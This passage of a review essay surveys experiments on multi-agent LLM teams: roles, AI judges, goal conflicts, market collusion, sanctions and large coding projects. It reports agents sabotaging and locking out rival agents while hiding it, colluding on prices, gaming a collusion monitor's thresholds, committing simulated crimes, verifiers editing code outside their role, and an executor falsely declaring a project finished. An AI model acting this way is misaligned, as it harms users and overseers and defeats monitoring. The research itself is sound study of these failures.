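Another way to separate the effect of roles from that of information is to remove only the roles. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of three agents that solved competition mathematics problems. In the ordinary version, a Planner broke the problem down, an Executor solved it, and a Reviewer decided whether to submit the answer. In the other version, all three agents got the same prompt, which told them that they were solving the problem together. Both versions had the same model, speaking order, access to earlier messages and limit on model calls.

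The roles shaped how the agents behaved. All three agents gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with role prompts, compared with at least 85% without them. But the first submitted answers were no less accurate without roles, and for one of the three models, gpt-oss-120b, they were about 5 percentage points more accurate.

Teams with and without roles differed after a wrong first answer, when an evaluator that knew the solution told the team it had failed and gave a hint. With the model gemma-4, teams without roles went on to solve 61% of the problems they had first got wrong, compared with 22% for teams with roles. This was mostly because the Reviewer was cautious about submitting answers. Teams with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers on these problems, against 3.20 for teams without, so they received fewer hints. In a further run on 400 problems, Yang and colleagues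 kept the role prompts but submitted the answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. The share of problems solved after a wrong first answer rose from 20% to 61%.

A role can therefore matter more for the decisions it lets an agent make than for the work it describes. Whether this helps or hurts depends on the evaluator, though. Few teams can consult someone who already knows the right answer, and if each submission is expensive or goes straight to a customer, a cautious Reviewer may be worth having. The experiment also doesn't compare assigned roles with chosen ones, because agents without roles mostly solved the whole problem three times over instead of dividing it.

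Free discussion has a different weakness, which is that agents may see all the information and still use it badly. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four different models hold an open discussion for four rounds, with no assigned roles, and then took a majority vote. On five standard sets of questions, the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Telling the team which member was the expert didn't close the gap. The agents tended to look for a compromise between the expert's view and the others', and this got worse as teams grew. The tendency to compromise also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

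Anthropic found something similar in groups of four agents deciding, for example, whom to hire. Each agent had some facts the others lacked, and the facts they had in common pointed to the wrong option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, voted for the right option in about 85% of cases, while groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Sequential lets agents avoid such compromises by staying silent when they have nothing to add, but an agent that speaks before the expert can't know that it should stay silent.

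### Up to 256 agents

Dochkina also tested very large groups. With GPT-4.1-mini and free role choice, quality hardly changed between 64 and 256 agents:

| Agents | Quality score |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.964 |
| 96 | 0.962 |
| 128 | 0.958 |
| 256 | 0.967 |

These 6,000 runs used only the easiest tasks, which cover one subject and take three to five steps. Scores were so close to the maximum of 1 that a better way of organising the group could hardly have raised them. In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents did not take part in the task. The result shows that agents in a large group can avoid hindering one another on an easy task, but a small group, or perhaps one agent, could have done that task as well. Dochkina's smallest groups had four agents, so there is no single-agent baseline at any level of difficulty.

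The hardest tasks involve people with conflicting interests and incomplete information, and on these the same model averaged only 0.614 in groups of 32 and 64 agents. A test of whether more agents help would need tasks like these. Dochkina describes the growth in cost as "sub-linear", meaning slower than the growth of the group. That fits an experiment with fixed roles, in which token use rose by only 12% as groups grew from 8 to 64 agents. But by her figures, quadrupling the group from 64 to 256 agents multiplied the cost by 4.6.

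She also found that groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names across the experiments, which she takes as a sign that agents adapt their specialisation to each task. But agents with different role names may still do the same work. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave a model professional titles for data-analysis tasks and found no gain over giving it no role. Instructions from an expert on how to carry out the analysis did help. In her experiments, the agents' decisions to sit out are better evidence of adaptation, since they change who does the work.

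### An AI model as the judge

All of Dochkina's scores come from AI judges marking solutions to invented tasks. She lists both the judges and the tasks as limitations, and notes that such judges may score longer answers higher. Nobody tried the solutions in a company. A judge that marks for completeness and coherence might also score Sequential higher simply because each agent can write its part to follow on from the others' text.

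An experiment on managers shows how unreliable such judgements can be. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams write reports about 43 laptops for a business audience. Every team had the same five roles, and the teams reporting on a given laptop used the same models in those roles. The manager could send work back for revision up to twice in the hierarchical teams, but could only comment in the flat ones.

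Five AI judges rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful than the hierarchical teams', at 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens. The judges agreed poorly on their marks, scoring 0.22 to 0.30 for usefulness and 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity of writing on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team wrote which also disagreed. One preferred the flat team's report in 14 of 20 pairs, and the other in 7 of 19.

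Agachan and colleagues counted hedging words such as "may" and "could", so part of the finding doesn't depend on the judges. The hierarchical teams' first drafts had about as many as the flat teams' reports, but after a manager sent a draft back, the writer mostly kept the text and added qualifications. The manager's power to overrule therefore changed the reports, although the count can't show whether the added caution was justified. Both kinds of team almost always got the facts about each laptop right, so the manager had few errors to catch.

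The gap Dochkina found between Sequential and Coordinator is much larger than the gap between these flat and hierarchical teams, and it appears with three models, so noise in the judging is unlikely to explain it. A bias in the judging towards one style of answer could still explain some of the gap, and running more tasks wouldn't remove that bias. Having people mark a sample of the solutions would help, and Dochkina names this as a priority.

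### Do weaker models need fixed roles?

Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. She bases this on comparing two models in groups of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 with fixed roles. When the models chose their own roles, Claude's score rose to 0.594 and GLM-5's fell to 0.519. She infers that a model must be able to judge its own competence, reason in several steps and follow instructions precisely before it can organise itself.

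But GLM-5 also chose its own roles under Sequential, where it scored 12% higher than under Coordinator, almost the same gain as DeepSeek's. The small GPT-4.1-mini gained 13% in the pilot. So a weaker model can do well with free choice, at least when it sees what the others have finished. GLM-5's two results are compatible if free choice hurts it only when it has to guess what the others are doing. They don't support a threshold that depends on the model alone. The comparison also couldn't locate such a threshold if one existed, because it has only one model on each side and Claude gained only 0.02.

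Dochkina also points to an experiment with 32 agents in fixed structures, in which Claude scored 0.689, compared with 0.875 under Sequential. She takes this as a sign that strong models benefit most from freedom. But DeepSeek scored 0.978 in the fixed structures and 0.829 under Sequential, which by the same reasoning would count against free choice. The fixed-structure and Sequential experiments also differed in group size and in other ways, so both changes are weak evidence about the effect of freedom.

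Some outside evidence suggests that weaker models gain more from structure. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) gave several models the same program specification in different formats. Gemini Flash built only 33% of the required connection points for other software when the specification was in ordinary prose, but all of them when it was a set of formal definitions in code. The format generally mattered more to weaker models, although OpenAI's stronger and weaker models were about equally sensitive to it. The study tested how precisely a designer should describe the job, so it leaves open whether the designer should also say which agent does what.

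Yang and colleagues tested that more directly by enforcing the roles. The Planner had to fill in a form with no space for a final answer, and the Reviewer could accept or reject an answer but not write one. In their main planned test, they found no reliable difference between models in how enforcement affected accuracy. Accuracy changed by −2.3 percentage points for gemma-4, −0.5 for gpt-oss-120b and +1.8 for Llama-3.3, the weakest of the three. Only the change for gemma-4 was statistically significant.

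The experiments also show how excluding unfinished runs could create a false pattern. Between 8% and 17% of the runs with enforced roles never finished because an agent kept breaking the required format, and this happened most often with the weakest model. Without those runs, every model seems to gain from enforcement, and the weakest seems to gain most. Strict roles may suit a weak model in principle but also give it more rules that it can fail to follow.

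### Eighty agents building a game

In August 2026, Anthropic tried something closer to real work. Groups of agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Groups ranged from 10 to 80 agents, and each got one of three prompts:

- The open prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
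- The fixed-role prompt also told them which kinds of team to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers.
- The "CEO" prompt put one agent in charge and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All three led to bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for human players. This is only weak evidence that roles don't matter, because better organisation won't improve the games if the models lack the judgement to make good ones. The experiment is still a useful contrast with Dochkina's because every group had the same forum and repository, so the prompts changed who assigned the work but not what agents could see.

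The change was also only on paper, since Anthropic describes no mechanism that made agents obey the CEO. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared roles defined only in the prompt with roles that the operating system enforces by blocking access to files. Each team had a planner, an agent that wrote the code and a verifier that was supposed to judge it. The two kinds of team completed tasks about equally often, but verifiers tried to edit the code themselves 256 times when only the prompt defined their role and 72 times when the system enforced it. Two groups with different organisation charts may therefore work in much the same way, which their success rates alone wouldn't show.

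The choice of model had a much clearer effect on the game-building groups. Anthropic first measured this by how many pull requests (proposals to add finished code to the main version) each group merged. Groups of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and groups running Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Groups running the newer models merged most of their pull requests.

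The second measure was how much agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share $w_f$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_f w_f\,(1-w_f)}{\sum_f w_f}.$$

An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores 0.32. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files to a considerable degree and merged most of its work.

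Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had in effect adopted a social law of one agent to a file, though no prompt told them to. This rule prevents collisions, but it works only if the parts of the program need little adjustment to one another. A designer who wants agents to improve each other's code would need both measures, since a high merge rate can mean either good coordination or hardly any contact. Anthropic averaged both measures over the three prompts, so the published figures don't show whether, for example, the CEO prompt led to more sharing than the open one.

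### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

The same study includes a task that is much easier to divide. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and an identical prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents chose where to look, and the prompt asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether a finding was new and genuine. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search assigned parts of the code without communicating with each other.

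| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed group | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Pre-assigned agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The self-directed group found about three times as many flaws per token as the pre-assigned agents. But roughly half of its finds were outside the core parts of each project, and the pre-assigned agents had been told to stay within those parts. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable when only flaws in the core code are counted. Halving the self-directed group's total gives about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the pre-assigned agents, but the pre-assigned agents found only 21 flaws, so chance could account for much of the difference.

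Most of the advantage therefore came from not restricting where agents could search, and that freedom doesn't require them to cooperate. A designer could have given it to agents that never exchanged messages, though they might then have searched the same places. The forum may have helped to prevent that, and the agents in the group did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of search. Testing a third group that could search anywhere but had no forum would show how much the cooperation contributed.

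The self-directed agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the pre-assigned agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Agents that choose their own work go where they expect the best results, and can skip places that an assignment would have made them check. Someone trying to find as many flaws as possible within a given budget might accept that, but anyone who has to vouch for a particular component would do better to assign an agent to it.

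The model mattered here as well. A self-directed group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, while one running Mythos Preview found 266. The task also suits free choice unusually well. An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't harm the other agents' work, whereas in the game a badly designed module can spoil everything that depends on it. All 45 agents also had the same goal, unlike the agents in Anthropic's experiments on conflicting instructions and competing sellers.

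## Experiments with agents whose goals conflict

### Three agents, three languages, one program

Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions clash. It gave three copies of the same model a virtual machine each and told them to rewrite a Python program that ran on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each trio for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

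With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, when in fact each was only following its own instructions. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the rest, for example by stopping each other's programs, locking each other out of the shared machine and disguising what they had done. Episodes could end in four ways:

- Force: one agent shuts the others out.
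- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all three agree on a settlement.
- No settlement: the conflict is still going on when time runs out.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Mythos 5 still fought in some of the episodes counted in the 98%. In these, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done, and only then did all three agree on a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner.

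Agents could reach truces once they worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many cases they removed their harmful code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and the other two agents eventually conceded. The conflict ended peacefully, but two agents had abandoned their instructions on terms the agents had set themselves.

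Tighter permissions would have prevented the worst of the sabotage, because the agents needed administrator rights on the shared machine to lock each other out. A lock like the one in Carlini's project would also have stopped the fight by reserving the program for whichever agent came first, but that is a poor way to choose a language. A manager can make a better choice if the three users work for one company, but if they work for different companies, the agents need a rule that all the companies have accepted beforehand.

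### A flooded queue

Agents can also badly disrupt each other's work without sabotage. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

Sending requests more often helps an agent only as long as the others don't do the same. A social law of, say, one request a minute would probably leave all the agents better off, but each would still gain by breaking it. The theory of social laws assumes that agents obey them, but the designer wouldn't need that assumption here, because the queue could ignore any request above the limit. Anthropic suggests a forum in which agents agree on a protocol, but adds that this would depend on their prompts, their motives and how readily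 the model cooperates.

Anthropic presents the flood as another case of copies of one model making the same choice, like the 18 agents that gave their branches the same name. Agents writing short fiction, with no guidance on the subject, repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a group had to build something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light). Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, which they could have discussed with each other.

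Agents that make the same choices can overwhelm a queue, just as agents that make the same errors can spoil a majority vote. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of flooding a queue, which fails only if ten or more do so. The queue fails about once in 90 million runs if the agents decide independently, but once in 20 if they always decide alike. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. Stock exchanges, where many trading programs may sell at once, can halt trading. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

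### Sellers that don't need to talk

The pricing experiments had three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this kind of market a Bertrand game. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competitors should undercut each other until the price is barely above cost.

When the sellers had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Removing all direct communication didn't stop them, because they could still see each other's prices on a public listings board and matched them to the penny.

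The board works as a substitute for the channel because it lets sellers see each other's prices, which is what they would need to know to keep an agreement. They can learn from those prices, without exchanging messages, that undercutting is unprofitable. Suppose that three sellers buy at 10 and sell at 15, and that 30 customers a day divide evenly among them. Each seller earns 50 a day. One that cuts its price to 14 gets all 30 customers and earns 120, but only until the others see the new price and match it. All three then earn 40 a day. The seller that cut its price gained 70 on the first day and loses 10 on every day after that, so its gain is gone within about a week. If the others match the price before any customers arrive, it gains nothing.

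A designer could hide rivals' prices from the sellers, but customers need to compare prices, and a seller's agent can pose as a customer. Restricting the messages between agents therefore has little effect when they can get the same information from the market.

Matching prices don't prove collusion, though, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under perfect competition. The size of the markup over the wholesale price therefore matters, but Anthropic's post doesn't report it. The explicit agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer also used an optional chat channel to fix prices. But its prompts described each agent as a pure execution algorithm with profit as its only goal, which may have made collusion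 more likely.

### A written ban and an enforced one

A designer who can't remove the signal can instead forbid collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the paper's market, two firms sell two products and decide in each round how much of each to make. The more they make, the lower the price. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can see past quantities, prices and profits.

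The two firms can collude by dividing the market, with each firm making only the product it can make more cheaply. The experiment replicates an earlier one in which one firm's costs were 40 per unit for the first product and 50 for the second, and its rival's were the reverse. The price of each product was $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total quantity of that product sold. If the firms compete, together they sell about 73 units of each product at a price of about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, they sell 60 units of each product at 70, and each firm earns 1,800.

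Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three regimes:

1. No rules: the firms simply maximise profit.
2. A written constitution: each firm's prompt forbids collusion and market division, but nothing happens to a firm that ignores it.
3. Enforced rules: a simple program, with no language model in it, watches the production figures for signs of collusion. It first issues a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, and as a last resort suspends the firm from the market. A firm that returns to competitive behaviour can earn credits that reduce its fines.

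The researchers ran each 90 times, divided equally among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised, and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with normal competition. Completely dividing the market in the example above would count as severe, the highest grade.

| | No rules | Written constitution | Enforced rules |
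|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The enforced rules reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The constitution lowered it for two copies of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Firms running different models colluded about as much as firms running the same one, although mixing models should help against identical mistakes.

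The reasoning behind the fines is that collusion stops paying when

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the evidence leads to a sanction, $S$ is what the sanction costs the firm, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, $\Delta\pi$ is 356 per round, and the lowest fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. That fine alone would deter a calculating firm if the chance of receiving it were above about 56% in each round.

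The firms evidently didn't give up at the first threat. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Every run showed at least some sign of collusion.

The experiment shows that the whole package worked better than the constitution, but not that the fines were the reason. Firms under the enforced rules also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover it, and the experiment included no version with notices but no fines. The program also monitors specialisation and dominance, which also determine the grade, so a firm that learned to stay just under the thresholds could get a good grade and still overcharge its customers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

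### An offender that ignores sanctions

Sanctions did much worse in a simulated town that Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) built for *Guardrails Between Agents*. The town's ten agents worked, talked and voted, and they could also punch, intimidate and rob each other or set fire to buildings. All ten ran on a Grok model, which the researchers chose as the worst case because a Grok town in an earlier simulation had turned violent and lost all its inhabitants within four days. One agent, Anchor, had a profile with instructions to create conflict.

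One study ran each of four regimes five times. Two regimes let agents report crimes at a police station and punished the offender if the report was proven. In the first, reports were proven about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In the second, a signed record of every action determined whether a report was proven.

| Regime | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
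|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Software refuses every crime | 0 | 0 |

The totals mostly reflect Anchor, and they varied between runs, from 2 to 123 crimes when proof was certain. Among the other nine agents, crime fell. Punishment can't explain much of that drop, because few victims walked to the police station. With certain proof, agents reported only 11 of the 260 crimes. But the prompts told agents what would follow a report, so the warning itself may have affected agents that had no particular wish to offend. If so, a stated rule can sometimes be useful, even though the constitution did little in the market experiment.

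Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let agents report crimes from anywhere. Agents now reported about a third of crimes. In four of five pairs of runs, they committed fewer crimes when proof was certain than when it was uncertain. Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The typical time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

By the researchers' estimate, offenders could still expect to gain more from crime than they lost. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 even if every report was proven, so the sanctions failed the condition $pS \ge \Delta\pi$, which requires the expected penalty to at least equal the gain. A penalty of 245 would have met it, but might not have deterred Anchor, whose reasoning treated a report as further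 conflict rather than as a loss. Fines reduced the profit that the firms in the market wanted, whereas sanctions may have given Anchor the conflict its profile instructed it to seek. Offenders also took revenge, committing 61 crimes against agents that had reported them in the first study's two sanction regimes.

The last row is zero by design, because the software refused every banned action. But agents kept trying those actions, and they switched crimes when they could. In a version that allowed a small quota of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching. A ban therefore has to cover every harmful action, including those that agents rarely use. The study banned only 4 of the town's 39 possible actions, all chosen because they were crimes, and didn't measure what honest agents would lose under a broader ban.

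*Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate, 2026) compares 30 agents behind a filter that blocks misleading messages with 30 agents without one. The group without the filter scores zero. But the score multiplies several factors, one of which is zero whenever a message is misleading, so the comparison mostly confirms that the filter blocked misleading messages.

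Who enforces the rules also matters. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them host the town. When the host was honest, a central guard prevented every crime. When the researchers programmed the host to cheat, its own side committed 71 crimes, it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them, and it convicted innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports. A shared record that each organisation checked for itself prevented all of this. The agents didn't adapt to the dishonest host. Those in the other two organisations filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, and no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. The researchers designed the shared record themselves, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. The agents had no means of attacking the record, so its security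 remains untested.

### Rules that agents choose to accept

Fining agents of independent firms requires some authority over them, so several experiments test arrangements that agents join voluntarily. A common test is the public goods game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put any number of them into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens but the contributor gets back only 0.4.

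*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose in each round between a group whose members could pay tokens to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues' summary, models trained to reason at length often avoided the sanctioning group and free-rode on others' contributions, while some ordinary models joined it and cooperated. Because punishing costs the punisher a token, a selfish agent prefers to leave it to others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite an experiment by Piatti and others in which, without rules, a shared resource collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario.

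*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing six models on four games. In one of them, the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The models were told to maximise their own points. The table shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

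| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with the partner's past and the past of its partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own past only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that players can let decide for them | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

A contract changes which action earns a player more. If both players accept a contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns only 1, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does. Even a completely selfish player should then cooperate. The players proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them, but the payments were automatic once they had accepted one.

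Reputation relies on other players to reward good behaviour, and these models didn't. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with a newcomer with no record. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement in the table, except the baseline without one, can in theory sustain full cooperation (with a slightly weaker guarantee for the simpler form of reputation). The large differences between the arrangements must therefore come from how the models used them. In a simulated population where more successful models gradually replaced the others, repeated play, mediators and contracts all came close to 100%.

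Binding promises can also make a bank run less likely. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank that would survive if its 15 depositors left their money in. Over 12 rounds, each depositor decided whether to withdraw. The bank failed in 77% of episodes, although no agent had instructions to harm it. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate dropped to 26%.

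For a borrower whose loans come due in stages, it worked best to ask lenders to sign an agreement to wait for repayment, without paying them to do so, which differed from the best arrangement in the other case. Across all the tests, agreements without payment attracted about twice as many early commitments as offers of money did. Success depended on getting many commitments early, before withdrawals led to more withdrawals.

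These coalitions are close to bounded autonomy, since agents decide whether to join and the environment enforces their commitment. But members could also see how much money the others had committed, whereas agents without a coalition couldn't communicate at all. Some of the improvement may come from that information and not from the binding promise. The way agents made decisions may also have exaggerated the panic. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used it to draw the agent's action at random. A depositor that gave a 10% probability in every round would have a 72% chance of withdrawing within the 12 rounds, even if it never considered withdrawal the better choice.

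### A town with a tourist boom

The problems so far came from agents that used their freedom too much. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) found that agents used it too little. They put 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses. Agents worked shifts and bought food, those that owned a business could set its prices and wages, and the software accounted for every rupee.

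The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists and runs with twelve times as many arrivals:

| | Many tourists compared with few |
|---|---|
| Business revenue | 4.62 times |
| Businesses with any sales | 1.50 times |
| Revenue per active business | 3.07 times |
| Wages | 1.03 times (no reliable difference) |
| Menu items whose price ever changed | 0.32%, compared with 0.27% |

Businesses took in far more money when there were many tourists, but almost none of the extra money reached the workers. Wages equaled 20% of revenue then, compared with 90% when there were few tourists. Agents also spent little of the money they received directly. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, and after 13 simulated days the agents still had 96.7% of it. People typically spend between 20% and 50% of such a windfall.

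No rule prevented the owners from raising wages or prices, but they hardly ever used the option. Only about 18 of the roughly 28,000 actions in a run set a price. A designer who leaves a decision to the agents can't assume that they will make it. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners that they can raise wages might be enough, but they didn't try it. The owners' menus were also sticky by design, and two weeks is a short time for wages to change even in a real town. But the agents were similarly slow to adapt to the town's rules. About 97% of their invitations to talk failed because of a limit on simultaneous conversations, and they kept sending them despite a clear error message.

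### How far the results carry over

These simulations are unreliable models of human society. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, compared language models with people in a consumer survey and found that the models reacted too weakly to trends and varied too little in their answers. Teo found that people contribute less to the shared pot as the rounds go by, while small Qwen models contributed the same or more. *Reimagining Agent-based Modeling with Large Language Model Agents via Shachi* (2025) came closer to real behavior, reproducing how markets reacted to a US tariff shock, but only when the agents had suitable memory and tools. In Regmi and colleagues' town, by contrast, removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, recommends using such simulations alongside other methods,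 since the results may reflect a model's quirks rather than the population it represents.

Those quirks matter to someone who wants to know how AI agents will behave. For that purpose, Anthropic's sellers need to resemble the agents that shops will use more than they need to resemble human shopkeepers. The main difficulty is that results depend on the choice of model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced one model with another, the typical agent ended up 23% poorer, and every other outcome they compared also changed. In Anthropic's conflict over programming languages, truces went from uncommon to nearly universal between models released within the same year. A percentage from one of these experiments may therefore no longer apply once the designer switches models.

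Findings that hold across several models are more reliable. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six pairings that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, and price-fixing appears with models from every major developer. But the experiments share other simplifications. The agents usually have a single goal, and there are no customers to complain, no lawyers, and no employer whose reputation a cartel would damage. The markets are also tiny. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose testing larger markets and firms that can communicate next. Either change could make collusion harder or easier to police than it was with two firms that couldn't communicate.

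## Observations of agent teams and communities at work

Evidence from agent teams doing real work differs from experimental evidence. Builders usually try one arrangement at a time, change several things when it fails, and publish an account of what worked. Such an account can show that a certain kind of team can do a job, or that a certain failure happens, but not how the same job would have gone under an arrangement nobody tried.

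### A browser and a compiler

Cursor and Anthropic each published reports in early 2026 on a group of agents writing one large program. Cursor's agents built a web browser. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the successive designs that the company tried.

The first team's agents had equal roles and no leader. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which they were supposed to lock before updating. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or tried to take it when they weren't allowed to. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three, because the twenty spent most of their time waiting.

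Cursor then replaced the lock with a check that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but Lin reports that without a hierarchy, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a complete feature.

So the company introduced leaders, in three versions:

1. A planner wrote a plan, an executor handed out the tasks to workers, and a judge decided afterwards whether to go round again. The slowest worker held up each round, and the system couldn't easily correct its course until the next one.
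2. A single executor planned, handed out tasks, and reviewed and merged the results without a break. It had too many jobs at once. Sometimes it stopped starting workers, did the work itself, or declared the project finished when it wasn't.
3. A root planner split the project among subplanners, which could split their parts again. Each worker carried out a task in its own copy of the code, without contact with other workers, and sent one written report to the planner that had requested the task.

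The design with subplanners ran for a week without human intervention. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code and, at their peak, made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour.

Cursor also had to remove some controls. It dropped an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers ended up queuing for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole system as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor now accepts a small, steady error rate, and Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. The overloaded executor and the queue for the integrator illustrate the limit on a hub that the theory predicts.

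Carlini's compiler team had no leader. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, its sixteen agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. For most of the project, the agents could divide the work by each picking a different test from the hundreds that were failing. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

The Linux kernel didn't divide up in this way. It was one giant job, which is why all sixteen agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again with the help of GCC, an established compiler that he could trust to be correct:

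1. The test program compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault isn't in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If it doesn't work, the agent switches some of those files to GCC and tries again, to narrow down where the fault is.

If one file in a set of 64 is at fault, for example, halving the set each time finds it in six builds. Agents could now find and fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some files worked separately but failed in pairs, and finding those pairs took a further search.

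The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor. But the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. New features also often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code. According to Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write.

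### Why a flat team worked for one and not the other

The two flat teams were about the same size, with sixteen and twenty agents, so size can't explain why only one of them succeeded.

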